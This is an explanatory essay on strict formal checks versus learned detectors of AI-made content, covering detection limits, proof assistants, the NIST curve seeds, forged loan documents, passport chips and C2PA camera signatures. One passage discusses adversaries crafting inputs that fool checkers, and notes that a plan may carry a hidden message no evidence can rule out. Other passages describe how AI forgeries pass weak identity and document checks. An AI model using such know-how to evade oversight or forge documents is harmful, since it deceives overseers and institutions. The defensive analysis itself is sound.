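# Strict formal checks against AI generators: documents, provenance, proofs and code

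## Strict checks, learned detectors, and when checking is easier than producing

A strict check is a fixed procedure that accepts an object only if it satisfies stated rules exactly, regardless of how plausible it looks. For example, a bicycle lock with four number wheels opens at only one of its 10,000 settings and stays shut if even one digit is wrong. Banks, passport offices, camera makers and mathematicians all rely on strict checks. A generator is whatever produces the object being checked. Today it is often an AI model, and its purpose may be to get a false or forged object past the check. Whether strict checks keep an advantage as generators improve depends mostly on what the rules require.

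The main alternative to a strict check is a learned detector, a model trained on examples to estimate whether something is genuine or AI-made. A spam filter works similarly. It scores each message by its resemblance to past spam, without using a definition of spam, and somebody chooses the score above which messages go to the junk folder.

A check is sound if it never accepts a false claim, whoever or whatever produced it. It is complete if it accepts every true claim that someone presents properly. A station turnstile, for example, is sound if nobody gets through without a valid ticket, and complete if it opens for every valid ticket. A check can have either property without the other. A turnstile that has rusted shut is sound but useless, because it also keeps out people with valid tickets.

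The specification is the exact statement that a check tests, which may differ from what people want to know. For example, a website's owners want passwords that are hard to guess, but their sign-up form tests for at least eight characters, a capital letter, a digit and a symbol, and "Password1!" meets that specification. The trusted base is all the software, hardware, keys and definitions that must be right for the result of a check to mean anything. When a cook weighs out 500 grams of flour, the trusted base is the scale's sensor and its calibration. If the scale reads 40 grams low, the cook will end up with 540 grams, however carefully they pour.

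Much of the recent interest in strict checks comes from mathematics. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, is a program in which people or AI systems write proofs so that a computer can check every step. The user states definitions and a theorem in a formal language, then supplies the argument, usually with help from automated routines that search for missing steps. A small part of the program, called the kernel, checks whether the resulting proof is valid. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the user writes the numbers as 2m and 2n and gives m + n as the number whose double is the sum. The kernel then checks that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n) follows from its built-in rules. Only the kernel has to be trusted. If it is correct, it rejects invalid proofs even when the search routines have bugs or an AI model wrote the whole argument.

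### Why learned detectors lose ground

The contest between generators and detectors began as a training method, the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN trains two neural networks against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated images and outputs the probability that each is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to make the discriminator err more. Ideally, the generated images end up following the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator outputs one half for every image. A detector can therefore be used to train the model whose output it is meant to detect.

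Diffusion models, which have largely replaced GANs, are trained without a discriminator, but they are also trained to match the distribution of real images. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (Aczel, Vettor and colleagues, 2025) calls the race asymmetric because a generator trained this way can in principle reach a point where no detector works.

How far any detector can get depends on the total variation distance between the two distributions. Let P(x) be the probability that the real source produces item x, and Q(x) the probability that the generator does. Then

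TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where the sum runs over all possible items. The distance is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when they have no item in common. Suppose that half the items are real and half generated, and grant the detector perfect knowledge of both distributions. The best it can do with item x is to name the likelier source. It is wrong whenever the less likely source produced x, and this adds ½ min(P(x), Q(x)) to the error rate. The minima add up to 1 − TV. The lowest possible error is therefore ½(1 − TV), and the highest possible accuracy is

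½ + TV/2.

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) derives this limit for AI-written text and notes that a better classifier cannot remove the overlap, because it is a property of the data. Suppose, for illustration, that only four images are possible. They make up 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of real images, and 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of a crude generator's output. The overlap is 60 percent, TV is 0.4, and no detector can exceed 70 percent accuracy. If an improved generator produces them 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent of the time, TV drops to 0.1 and the ceiling to 55 percent. At TV = 0, no detector does better than a coin toss if real and generated images are equally common. If they are not, the ceiling is the share of the more common class, as Aczel and colleagues prove. For example, if nine images in ten are real, no detector can beat the 90 percent accuracy of calling every image real.

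Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) brought total variation (TV) distance into the debate over AI text in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, and their estimates of the distance shrank as language models became more advanced. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) gives the limit in a form more relevant to anyone facing an accusation. The share of AI texts that a detector flags can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. If TV is 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of human texts catches at most 11 percent of AI texts. A flag is also less reliable when AI text is rare. Schnell gives the example of a detector that is right 95 percent of the time on both human and AI essays. If 1 percent of 10,000 essays are AI-written, it flags 95 AI essays and 495 human ones, so a flagged essay has only a 16 percent chance of being AI-written.

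Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that as long as there is any gap δ between the distributions of human and AI output, enough independent samples from the same source make detection reliable. The number needed grows like 1/δ², so a gap of 0.1 requires on the order of a hundred samples and a gap of 0.01 requires ten thousand. This helps someone investigating an account that has posted thousands of pictures, but not an editor who has only one photograph.

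Detectors in current use perform well below the theoretical ceiling because they were trained on older generators. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 published image detectors, without retraining them, on pictures from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026. Most scored close to 50 percent, and three missed at least 99.8 percent of the generated images. One of those three rose from 49.7 to 87.1 percent after retraining on 12,660 images from the new collection, and a detector that Ding and colleagues built reached 88.5 percent. By the formula, 88.5 percent accuracy on equal shares of real and generated images means a total variation distance of at least 0.77 within that collection, so recent generators still leave plenty of traces. But what the detectors learned transferred poorly, and the best retrained detector scored only 69.8 and 68.3 percent on two other recent collections.

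Video detectors have also become less accurate on newer fakes. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) reports results as AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real clip. Chance is 50 percent. Two detectors that scored 94.3 and 92.3 percent on an earlier benchmark of manipulated faces fell to 49.8 and 63.1 percent on clips from seven newer generators. Human viewers recognised 52.6 percent of the fakes. All the detectors in this comparison had trained on a dataset from 2019, so the drop reflects outdated training data as much as better fakes.

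Retraining can close much of the gap. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a continually revised detector that exceeded 99 percent balanced accuracy on 18 of the 21 generators in a 2025 benchmark. The newest generators are harder to detect. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), the best detector for each generator reached 99.8 percent on the old Stable Diffusion 1.3 but only 76.4 percent on GPT-Image-2. Updating works as long as somebody keeps collecting fresh fakes and the fakes keep differing from real images, but a detector's builders control only the collecting.

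### Soundness, counting and three kinds of rule

A check is sound if it rejects every false claim, whatever evidence accompanies it. This guarantee does not depend on how likely any claim or piece of evidence is, so a better generator cannot weaken it. Accuracy, by contrast, is an average over the items a source tends to produce, so it changes when the source does.

Two factors greater than 1 serve as a certificate that a number is composite, and the check is to multiply them. For example, 13 and 17 show that 221 is composite. No such factors exist for 223, which is prime, so even a far more capable model could not produce them. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, an essay by the mathematician John D. Cook, gives other examples of certificates, which can show that a large number is prime, that a solution to an optimisation problem is the best possible, or that a problem has no solution.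 Finding a solution may require a powerful machine even when a phone can check its certificate.

Many checks in daily use lack this property and rely instead on a blind guess being unlikely to pass. If a rule imposes k independent yes-or-no constraints, and a random object meets each one half the time, a blind guess passes them all with probability 2^−k. That is about one in a thousand for k = 10, one in a million for k = 20, and 3 in 10^39, a negligible chance, for k = 128.

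The argument holds only for a generator that guesses. One that computes the constrained part of an object from the rest passes every time, whether k is 10 or 10,000. For example, if the last digit of an account number must equal the last digit of the sum of the others, a guess is right one time in ten, but a generator can always get it right by adding the other digits. Models that can run code do such sums without error. We therefore learn little from the number of constraints unless we also know whether an acceptable object exists when the claim is false and, if it does, who can find it.

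A check that anyone can compute, such as the check digit on an identity document or the total on an invoice, catches typing errors and careless forgers but very little else. Passing it shows only that whoever made the document did the arithmetic.

Some checks are easy to run but hard to pass without a secret key. A digital signature is a number computed from a file and a private key, and anyone can test it with the matching public key. Some string of bits would pass as the signature for a forged photograph, but nobody knows a practical way to find it without the key, so a forger can only guess. Cameras that sign their pictures rely on this. The protection lasts as long as the key stays secret and the mathematical problem behind the signature stays hard to solve. Even then, as Schnell notes, a valid signature does not make the recorded history true or complete.

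Finally, some rules can be met by an object only if the claim is true. The pair of factors and a formal proof are both examples. No acceptable object exists for a false claim, so guessing, computing or stealing a key cannot produce one. Anyone who wants to mislead people with such a check must find a specification that means less than its readers suppose, or a fault in the trusted base.

### The seeds of the US elliptic curves

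Counting can also settle questions about the past, when the bits in question were fixed long ago. In October 2026 an internal version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, worked out the origin of the "seed" numbers behind widely used US cryptographic standards. Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the seeds with independently written code.

The standards concern ECDSA, a digital signature method that uses elliptic curves, which are equations of a particular form. The US standards body NIST published its set of curves in 2000. Each curve depends on a coefficient derived from a 160-bit seed by a hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can aim for a chosen result. Somebody could still have tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a secret weakness. The National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explanation,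 according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). The best available story was that Jerry Solinas, an agency employee, had hashed a joke sentence and later forgotten it.

According to *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026), Claude next guessed that the software of the time had used a random-number routine from the C standard library. Some of the seeds had a zero in the top bit of every 32-bit word, a pattern that would occur by chance once in 5,810 times but that one such routine always produces. For the curves in common use, where fewer bits of the routine's output survived, Claude used lattice reduction to recover the routine's internal state. It then ran the routine backwards to its starting value, which was a clock reading.

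Finding this took a quarter of a century, but the check is short. It starts the routine, drand48, with the time in seconds since 1970, collects the output a byte at a time, cuts it into strings of 20 bytes, and tries each string as a seed until one gives a valid curve. With the starting value 871696354, which is 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd string is the published seed of P-256, a curve used in many of the certificates that secure the web. Valsorda's code regenerates ten published seeds this way from six starting times in 1997 and 1998.

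This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, even counting only one of the ten seeds. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. Allowing 10,000 strings for each starting time gives some 630 billion strings, or roughly 2^39, while there are 2^160 possible seeds. If the P-256 seed had nothing to do with the routine, the chance that one of those strings would equal it would be about 2^−121, or 4 in 10^37. Even if Claude had also searched through a million other routines, the chance would be only about 2^−101.

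Computation does not help a false explanation pass here, as it would with a check digit. The seeds have been in print since 2000, so a model fabricating an origin for them would need a short recipe that outputs exactly those bits. Fewer than 2^40 recipes fit into less than 40 bits, so at most one 160-bit string in 2^120 has a recipe that short. A longer recipe could hide the answer in odd-looking constants, so it matters that drand48 is a standard routine whose constants were public long before anyone looked for the seeds' origin.

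An exact match therefore settles where the seeds came from. Whether someone chose a convenient second to run the routine is a separate question, with a different specification. Valsorda answers it by counting again. Free choice of any second in 1997 and 1998, and of any of the first 16 suitable candidates, would have given the agency barely 30 bits of freedom. The attack that the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described as a possibility needed 70 bits. The routine also yields about twice as many valid seeds as the standards contain. In the run that produced P-256, for example, the 876th string was just as suitable, and nobody has explained why it went unused.

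### Whether checking is easier in general

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any visitor can tell whether the site works. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. The ideal task meets five conditions: people agree on what counts as a good solution, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality closely, and solutions can be better or worse by degrees. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers, a fast and reliable check scores them, and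 training strengthens whatever scores high.

Wei does not claim that checking is always easier. Confirming the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes one sentence to propose and years to test. People can sometimes make checking easier with advance work, such as preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests for a programming problem.

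The law implies that if a strict check is easy to run, it is also easy to train a model to pass it. Checks that anyone can compute should be the first to stop working. A check that only true claims can pass should hold up better, because training a model to pass it means training the model to find real proofs.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment theorist, rejects the general claim that checking is easier than producing. His best-known counterexample is about whether a computer program eventually halts. It is easy to write a program that halts, since one line that prints a word will do, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts. Wentworth sees the same pattern in practical work. Writing secure software is easier than establishing that somebody else's software is secure. Reviewing a scientific paper looks easier than writing one only because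 nobody expects the reviewer to catch every error.

Critics replied that a checker does not have to rule on borderline cases. Someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches high can approve a twelve-inch pile at a glance and ask for more sand if the pile is barely over six. Similarly, a checker can reject every program that contains a loop or calls itself. Even a simple tool can apply this test, and every program that passes is certain to halt, though many that fail would also halt. This policy gives up completeness but keeps soundness, which is the right choice for most purposes.

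A second objection was that Wentworth had left out the evidence. In complexity theory, verifying a claim means checking it together with a proof, and the halting program came without one. For example, anyone can multiply two large primes and publish the product, but someone who sees only the product has no practical way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the primes are published too, the check is quick. There is also a general argument that checking need never be harder than producing, provided that the question is fixed and the evidence can take any form, because at worst the checker can rerun the producer's method and look at the answer.

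Wentworth responded by introducing an adversary. He argued that the difficulty comes from having to handle every possible input, and that an opponent who chooses the input will look for one that fools both the check and the person behind it. Sending back anything doubtful doesn't protect against an object designed to look fine. The critics proposed using a second AI system to find the flaw, because a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed to it. With software, one can confirm it by running the attack. Some contests invite C programs that hide malicious behaviour behind innocent-looking code, and laypeople can generally follow the trick in a winning entry once someone explains it.

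But confirming one flaw does not show that there are no others, and a cycle of finding and fixing flaws has no obvious end. Wentworth added that a flaw too subtle for people to confirm would also tend to go unnoticed, so the lack of recorded cases proves little. That is a fair point, though it can make the worry hard to test. The most useful suggestion from the other side was to look for flaws that take an expert ten or a hundred hours to confirm, in fields where an experiment eventually gives the answer, and see how common they are.

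Adversaries are a serious problem for human judges and learned detectors because they can search for inputs that these judges and detectors get wrong. A sound strict check never accepts a false claim, so in the halting example it loses only completeness, meaning that it fails to accept some programs that do halt. That loss can be large. Some claims are easy to support, since a program without loops will clearly halt and a number's factors prove that it is composite. But nobody knows what short piece of evidence would prove a claim such as "this plan contains no hidden message", so a check that requires evidence will reject honest plans along with dangerous ones.

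## Forged bank statements and identity documents

Financial and identity documents repeat information that a checker can compare. A bank statement lists an opening balance, every payment in and out, and a closing balance. An account that opens the month with $1,200, receives $3,000 and pays out $2,650 must close at $1,550, and any other figure means something on the page is wrong. The account number usually appears more than once on a statement. An applicant's taxpayer number should be the same on every tax form, and the account that receives their salary should appear among their bank statements.

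A program can test all these rules exactly. But anyone can compute values that satisfy them, so the rules catch only forgers who are careless or whose tools make mistakes.

### The check digits in a passport

A passport's photo page has two lines of text at the bottom, called the machine-readable zone. Each line has 44 characters, made up of capital letters, digits and chevrons, in a format set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. The zone repeats details printed higher up the page, such as the holder's name, nationality and date of birth, in a typeface that scanners read easily. Several of these entries end in a check digit, which lets the scanner confirm it has read them correctly.

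To compute the digit, multiply the characters from left to right by 7, 3, 1, 7, 3, 1 and so on, add up the products, divide by 10 and keep the remainder. Letters count as 10 to 35, and the chevrons that fill empty positions count as 0. The specimen in ICAO's *Specifications for Machine Readable Passports (MRPs) and other TD3 Size MRTDs* belongs to a citizen of the fictional state of Utopia who was born on 12 August 1974. The zone gives this date as 740812, and the sum is

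7×7 + 4×3 + 0×1 + 8×7 + 1×3 + 2×1 = 49 + 12 + 0 + 56 + 3 + 2 = 122.

Dividing 122 by 10 leaves 2, so the specimen reads 7408122.

If a scanner mistakes the 8 for a 3, the sum drops to 87 and the remainder becomes 7, which does not match the printed 2. Misreading a single digit always causes a mismatch, because the sum changes by the difference between the two digits multiplied by 7, 3 or 1, which is never a multiple of 10. The rule also catches most swaps of neighbouring digits. It misses swaps where the digits differ by 5, such as 2 and 7, because the sum then changes by 10, 20 or 30.

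The rule does very little to stop a forger, because a program that applies the published rule gets every check digit right. Someone who instead guesses the check digit for an invented date of birth is right one time in ten. The lower line has five check digits, for the passport number, date of birth, expiry date, personal number and most of the line as a whole, so a blind guess at all five succeeds once in 100,000 tries. None of them covers the holder's name or nationality, which are among the details that matter most.

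Genuine passports sometimes fail as well. ICAO describes batches in which the machine-readable zone gave a different date of birth from the printed one, or gave the country of birth instead of the citizenship, and it has a standard code for reporting wrongly calculated check digits. The issuing state usually recalls such passports, but people may have to travel on them until the replacements arrive. States can therefore publish signed lists of known errors so that border officers do not treat every mismatch as a forgery. The check works well for catching reading errors, which it was designed to do, but it is neither sound nor complete as a test of whether a passport is genuine.

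### What three loan reviewers noticed

Simple rules can still be useful if forgers break them and somebody checks. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies how often both happen when experienced people review AI-altered loan documents.

The forgeries started from 47 genuine PDFs that 12 banks, brokerages, card issuers, employers and payroll providers had issued to the first author between 2024 and 2026. The files included bank and credit card statements, payslips and tax forms. AI coding agents used the team's own editing tool to replace the holder's identity with those of three fictitious applicants, leaving the fonts, layout, amounts, dates and balances unchanged. This produced 134 forged files in packages of 47, 42 and 45.

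The team then hired three freelancers who had worked as underwriters or loan processors. Each received one package and a fee of $25 or $30 for a job advertised as taking one to three hours, which allows at most about four minutes per file. The reviewers knew the work was for research, but not that anyone had altered the files. The team asked them to carry out an ordinary review, raise any concerns about authenticity, and mark each file as Clear, Suspicious or Insufficient information, with an explanation. One reviewer skipped two files, which left 132 judgements.

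The reviewers marked 115 files as Clear, 15 as Suspicious and two as Insufficient information. Ren and colleagues compared every stated concern with the original document to see whether an edit had caused it. An edit was the cause in 14 cases, or 10.6 percent of the judgements. Reviewers had marked twelve of those files Suspicious. The other two, marked Insufficient information, were letters confirming a balance, whose account number no longer matched the brokerage statement.

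All 14 concerns came from mismatched identifiers, and none from the appearance of an edited field. Nine involved an account number that differed within one file, three involved a taxpayer number that differed between files, and two involved the balance letters. Reviewers also questioned the appearance of seven savings statements, where transactions looked cropped or the background seemed inconsistent, but the genuine statements had the same shaded bands. They suspected three more files only because of oddities in the originals, such as a brokerage account that really was empty.

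Reviewers raised a valid concern about 9 of the 23 files that contradicted themselves, but about just 5 of the 78 that disagreed only with other files in the package. They caught none of the 31 files in which the team's checks found no disagreement. Nobody noticed that the account numbers on payslips did not match those on the bank statements.

A program that compared every identifier would have had something to report in 101 of the 132 files, compared with 14 for the reviewers. It would be less useful to a lender than these figures suggest, because a lender doesn't have the originals that showed the team which disagreements came from an edit. Honest applicants' documents can also disagree, because people have several accounts, move house, or receive statements that hide different parts of the same account number. Ren and colleagues did not measure how many false alarms an automatic comparison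 would raise.

The disagreements were also mistakes by the editing software. The team knew about them and left them in, so the 10.6 percent figure comes from forgeries with known flaws. A forged account number doesn't have to contradict the rest of the forgery, and better tools would make fewer such mistakes. Reviewers might then find other evidence or ask the bank. The study did not test a fully consistent package. It also changed no amounts, so it did not test whether reviewers would notice totals that don't add up.

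Only three people reviewed the files, and each saw a different package, so the detection rate could easily be quite different for other people or other files. One reviewer reported mislabelling some results, and the correction changed 18 labels from Suspicious to Clear, leaving only 15 Suspicious labels across all three packages. Most of the files without a disagreement were credit card statements, so the type of document may explain part of the difference between the groups. The reviewers saw no genuine files, so the study cannot show how often they would have suspected an honest applicant. The paper comes from Scam.ai, a company that sells document-fraud detection, although a footnote describes some of the authors as independent researchers. The evidence best supports the modest conclusion that these reviewers found forgeries by comparing numbers and that looking at the page did not help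 them.

### Generated pictures of identity cards

Many online services ask customers for a photograph of their passport, usually with a selfie, as part of the identity checks known as "know your customer" (KYC). In April 2025 the Polish investor Borys Musielak wrote on X that he had used GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, to make a replica of his own passport in five minutes, and that most automated KYC systems would probably accept it. News reports soon presented this prediction as a tested result. Paganini (2025), in *Expert used ChatGPT-4o to create a replica of his passport*, repeated a report that the picture had passed the checks of the financial platforms Revolut and Binance.

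Musielak told the journalist L0la L33tz that he "never tested this passport against any KYC system" and was sure it would fail a proper one. L33tz also notes in *AI-Passport Scares Are Pushing For Digital IDs* that Musielak had invested in a company that sells electronic identity checks, the remedy his post recommended.

Other fakes have passed, including a document from an underground service called OnlyFake that reporters at 404 Media used to get through the identity check of OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) reports that the service charged about $15 per document and that its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000. It is less certain how much of this work generative AI did. OnlyFake advertised "neural networks", but Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*,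 thinks it more likely that the service filled in ready-made templates and used AI for extras such as portraits and signatures.

Vinogradov tested the image models available in late 2025, including versions of Stable Diffusion, Flux, Qwen and Nano Banana, and examined the results as a document examiner would. When the models generated an identity card from a description, they wrote gibberish instead of text and made the card too clean and flat. Several put bears on Californian driving licences. They did better starting from an existing picture, but still damaged the details that make a card hard to copy. They smoothed away fine background patterns and made tiny print unreadable, sometimes in parts of the card they were supposed to leave alone. A portrait meant to look laser-engraved came out as a grey digital photograph, and an imitation of inkjet printing lacked the irregular dots that a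 real printer leaves.

Vinogradov concludes that the models could imitate a document's general appearance but not its structural and forensic detail. The study consists of one examiner's observations on selected examples, without scores, and it used models with no special training. Its conclusion also depends on a clear image, because an examiner cannot tell from a blurred or heavily compressed photograph whether the dots and fine patterns were ever there. Vinogradov regards such photographs as a major weakness of remote checks.

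Vinogradov's list describes one generation of image models, and the finding may no longer hold because models have improved since. An examiner who can tilt the card or feel its surface can still tell an engraved portrait from a picture of one. But an online service receives only pixels, and further training can remove faults such as missing dots and smoothed patterns.

The best recent evidence concerns ordinary documents such as receipts and invoices. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested learned detectors on AIGDoc, a new collection of 27,000 document images generated or edited with 13 AI methods. The detectors had to tell these images from an equal number of real ones, so random guessing would score 50 percent. The best of nine existing detectors averaged 70.2 percent. On images from GPT-Image-2, one of the newer models, eight of the nine scored between 47 and 52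 percent.

These detectors do worse on documents than on ordinary photographs. In a preliminary test, Fu and colleagues ran 545 photographs of documents and 545 of other subjects through the same image models. Six detectors averaged about seven percentage points lower AUROC on the documents. One reason seems to be that a page is mostly blank paper, which holds few traces of the generator. Most detectors did better on parts of a page dense with text. With the false alarm rate fixed at 5 percent, one detector caught 45 percent of the generated images from blank areas and 63 percent from dense ones.

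Fu and colleagues then trained their own detector on 46,000 photographs of documents and had it examine the area with the most text. It averaged 85.3 percent overall and scored 83.9 percent on GPT-Image-2, but only about 60 percent on Nano-Banana-2. Its score fell to 50.0 percent when Nano-Banana-2 had edited files that were digital from the start, such as electronic statements, rather than photographs of paper. No detector in the comparison exceeded 51.1 percent on those files.

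One existing detector was right only 17.5 percent of the time when distinguishing edited files from originals. Reversing its answers would have made it right 82.5 percent of the time, so the two were clearly different, but the detector had learned the wrong signs from other kinds of image.

Detectors have similar weaknesses with identity cards. Das and colleagues tested publicly available detection models on synthetic cards unlike any they had been trained on, and even the strongest accepted more than a quarter of the fakes as genuine. Neither this test nor AIGDoc repeats Vinogradov's close examination with newer image models, so it is still unknown how well those models reproduce security printing. For a service that relies on an automatic check of a photograph, the poor detector results matter more.

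### Rules written by language models

Document examiners also know how real documents were made, and programmers can turn this knowledge into strict rules. *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (Schmidberger, Eberhardinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a German system that checks scans of passports, birth certificates and driving licences from around the world. Engineers had written its rules by hand. One simple rule checks that the date of issue is not in the future, and another checks that it was a working day in the issuing country. The most elaborate rule compares a document with all others of its type in the database to check whether its number fits its date of issue, since many authorities number their documents in order.

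The team wanted language models to write more such rules from plain-language descriptions. Police data could not leave the premises, so the team used two small open models that run on a single graphics card. They first trained the models on the system's own code, then on 35 rules written by experts, 100 synthetic rules and a large table of document properties. They tested the models on ten new rules at each of two difficulty levels, with five attempts per rule. An attempt counted as correct only if the program's output exactly matched the output of a reference solution.

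Without the extra training, neither model succeeded once. The best trained versions succeeded in 26 percent of attempts at the easier level and 30 percent at the harder one. Many failures came from errors in the opening lines, which decide whether a rule applies to the document. When those errors were disregarded, the best results rose to 44 and 50 percent. These figures are weak evidence of what the much stronger models of late 2026 could do. Given these failure rates, somebody has to test each rule before using it, which is easier than testing a learned detector because an expert can read the code.

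If a document breaks a rule of this kind, that is a reason to look at it more closely. Schmidberger and colleagues stress that a genuine document can trigger a warning and that an expert makes the final decision. For example, an office might have issued a licence on a public holiday, or a clerk might have typed the wrong date.

The rules also differ in how hard they are for a forger to satisfy. Choosing a working day takes only a calendar, but passing the test of document numbers requires knowing roughly which numbers the authority was issuing at the time, which the police have in a database. A rule with simple code can therefore be hard to satisfy if it depends on records the forger does not have. A lender that asks a bank to confirm a statement also relies on such records. Ren and colleagues recommend this kind of independent confirmation because an applicant's own files can agree with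 each other without having come from the bank.

### The signed chip in an electronic passport

The chip in an electronic passport stores the holder's details and photograph, along with a digital signature from the issuing state that confirms them. According to ICAO's *ePassport Basics*, more than 140 states and other bodies issue these passports, and over a billion are in circulation.

Each state has a central signing authority, which certifies the keys of the offices that produce its passports. When an office makes a passport, it hashes each group of data on the chip and signs the list of hashes with its private key. A border system recomputes the hashes from the chip's data and compares them with the signed list. It then checks the signature with the office's public key, and confirms that the state certified that key and has not revoked it. If somebody has changed one letter of the name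 or replaced the photograph, the hashes no longer match. ICAO's *ePassport Validation Roadmap Tool* calls this procedure passive authentication, and every electronic passport must support it.

A forger can work out the check digit for a passport date such as 740812 from the date alone. The passport's digital signature also depends on a private key that never appears in the passport. Collecting any number of perfect pictures of printed pages, or training an image model on them, brings a forger no closer to having that key.

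The signature proves that the state approved the data, but not that the chip is the original, because an exact copy of the data would carry the same valid signature. Some passports guard against copying with a second private key, which stays in the chip's protected memory. The chip uses this key to answer a fresh challenge from the reader. ICAO leaves this protection optional. A copied chip would still hold the original owner's photograph, so an officer or a camera has to compare that photograph with the traveller's face. ICAO also tells officers to compare the chip's data with the printed page, since the page can be forged even if the chip is valid.

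The check also requires the right certificates. States can exchange them through an ICAO directory, which had 111 members according to Biometric Update's *Nigeria achieves full ICAO PKD integration for its biometric passport*. Bielby (2026) reported in *ICAO launches next-gen passport verification platform* that ICAO launched a new version of the directory in March 2026. Countries outside the directory have to exchange certificates one by one, which takes time. Another page of ICAO's *ePassport Validation Roadmap Tool* explains that operators can program a border system to skip the signature test and only read the data when the system lacks the issuing state's certificate. According to the passport standard, many states do not yet carry out the chip checks as specified.

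Sometimes the chip does not respond. The passport may be an older type without one, the chip may have broken, or somebody may have damaged it on purpose. ICAO advises officers to find out whether the passport should have a chip and, if so, to look for tampering. A passport with no sign of ever having had a chip goes through the usual inspection, which depends on the printed page, the machine-readable zone and the officer's experience.

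Online services face this problem more often. Das and colleagues say that chip checks need suitable readers and do not fit many remote procedures. They also mention relay attacks, in which a genuine chip in one place responds to a reader in another. Experts cited by Paganini want more services to read the chip by NFC, a short-range radio link. A service that accepts a photograph of a passport gets no protection from the signature on its chip. Most bank statements and payslips have no equivalent that lenders routinely check, so the reviewers in the loan study could examine only the pages.

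A state can sign false information. The Secure Identity Alliance's *Understanding Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) in Passport Management* describes "falsely obtained genuine" passports, which an authority issues based on a false application. Such a passport has the right paper, the right check digits and a valid digital signature. Only the passport office can stop it, and the evidence there may be other documents, including some without a digital signature.

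## Signed provenance for photographs: the Nikon Z6 III and the C2PA standard

A state signs passport data with a key that never leaves its offices, but a camera that signs photographs has to carry its key with it, and the person holding the camera may want to cheat. Several manufacturers have nevertheless begun to sign pictures at the moment of capture, so that an editor can check where a photograph came from instead of judging how real it looks. Better image models do not weaken this check, because it does not depend on the picture's appearance. Its value depends on which pictures a camera will sign and what happens to the file afterwards.

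The cameras follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose more than 300 members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the coalition draws on an Adobe initiative and a joint project of the BBC and Microsoft, and Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with the feature in October 2023. AI image generators use the same standard to label their output.

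### How a camera makes a manifest

A manifest is the signed block of metadata that records a file's origin and edits. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification contains the rules for making one (C2PA, 2026).

When a photographer takes a picture, the camera first writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file, such as the camera model and that the camera created the picture. One assertion, the hard binding, contains a cryptographic hash of the file's bytes. The hash cannot cover the manifest, because the manifest is stored in the same file and contains the hash. The assertion therefore also lists which bytes to leave out.

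Next, the camera hashes every assertion and collects the hashes in a structure called the claim. It signs the claim with its private key and adds a certificate that contains the matching public key. If it has a connection, it can also have a timestamp authority confirm that the signature existed at a certain time. Then it embeds the whole manifest in the JPEG file.

A validator, the program that checks manifests, recomputes all of this. If someone brightens a single pixel, the hash of the file no longer equals the one in the hard binding. A forger can write the new hash into that assertion, but then the assertion no longer matches the claim. Updating the claim to match invalidates the signature, and a new signature requires the private key.

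Anyone can generate a pair of keys and sign a claim, however, so the validator also has to find out whose key it is. The manufacturer signs the camera's certificate, a higher authority signs the manufacturer's, and the chain should end at a certificate on a trust list. C2PA's official list held 26 certificates in mid-2026, according to Goedecke's *C2PA only works if everything is signed*. C2PA calls a manifest "valid" if the signature and everything the signature covers pass the checks, and "trusted" only if the chain also leads to an accepted authority. A manifest signed with a homemade certificate can therefore be valid without being trusted.

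When the photographer crops the picture, the editing program adds a second manifest with a new hard binding and keeps the first as part of the file's history. The camera's hash no longer matches the cropped file, so anyone who relies on the edited picture is relying on the editing program's record of its changes as well as on the camera.

Hard bindings break easily. Resaving a JPEG at slightly lower quality breaks the binding because it changes most of the file's bytes, even though nobody could see the difference. C2PA therefore also allows soft bindings, which depend on the picture's content rather than its exact bytes. A soft binding can be a fingerprint (a short summary that stays about the same when the picture is resized or compressed) or a watermark (a hidden signal in the pixels). If a website has removed the manifest, a soft binding can help find a stored copy of it in an online repository.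 Two different pictures can have the same fingerprint, so the specification forbids using a soft binding as a hard one, and C2PA (2025) recommends that a person review any fingerprint match.

### What a valid signature proves

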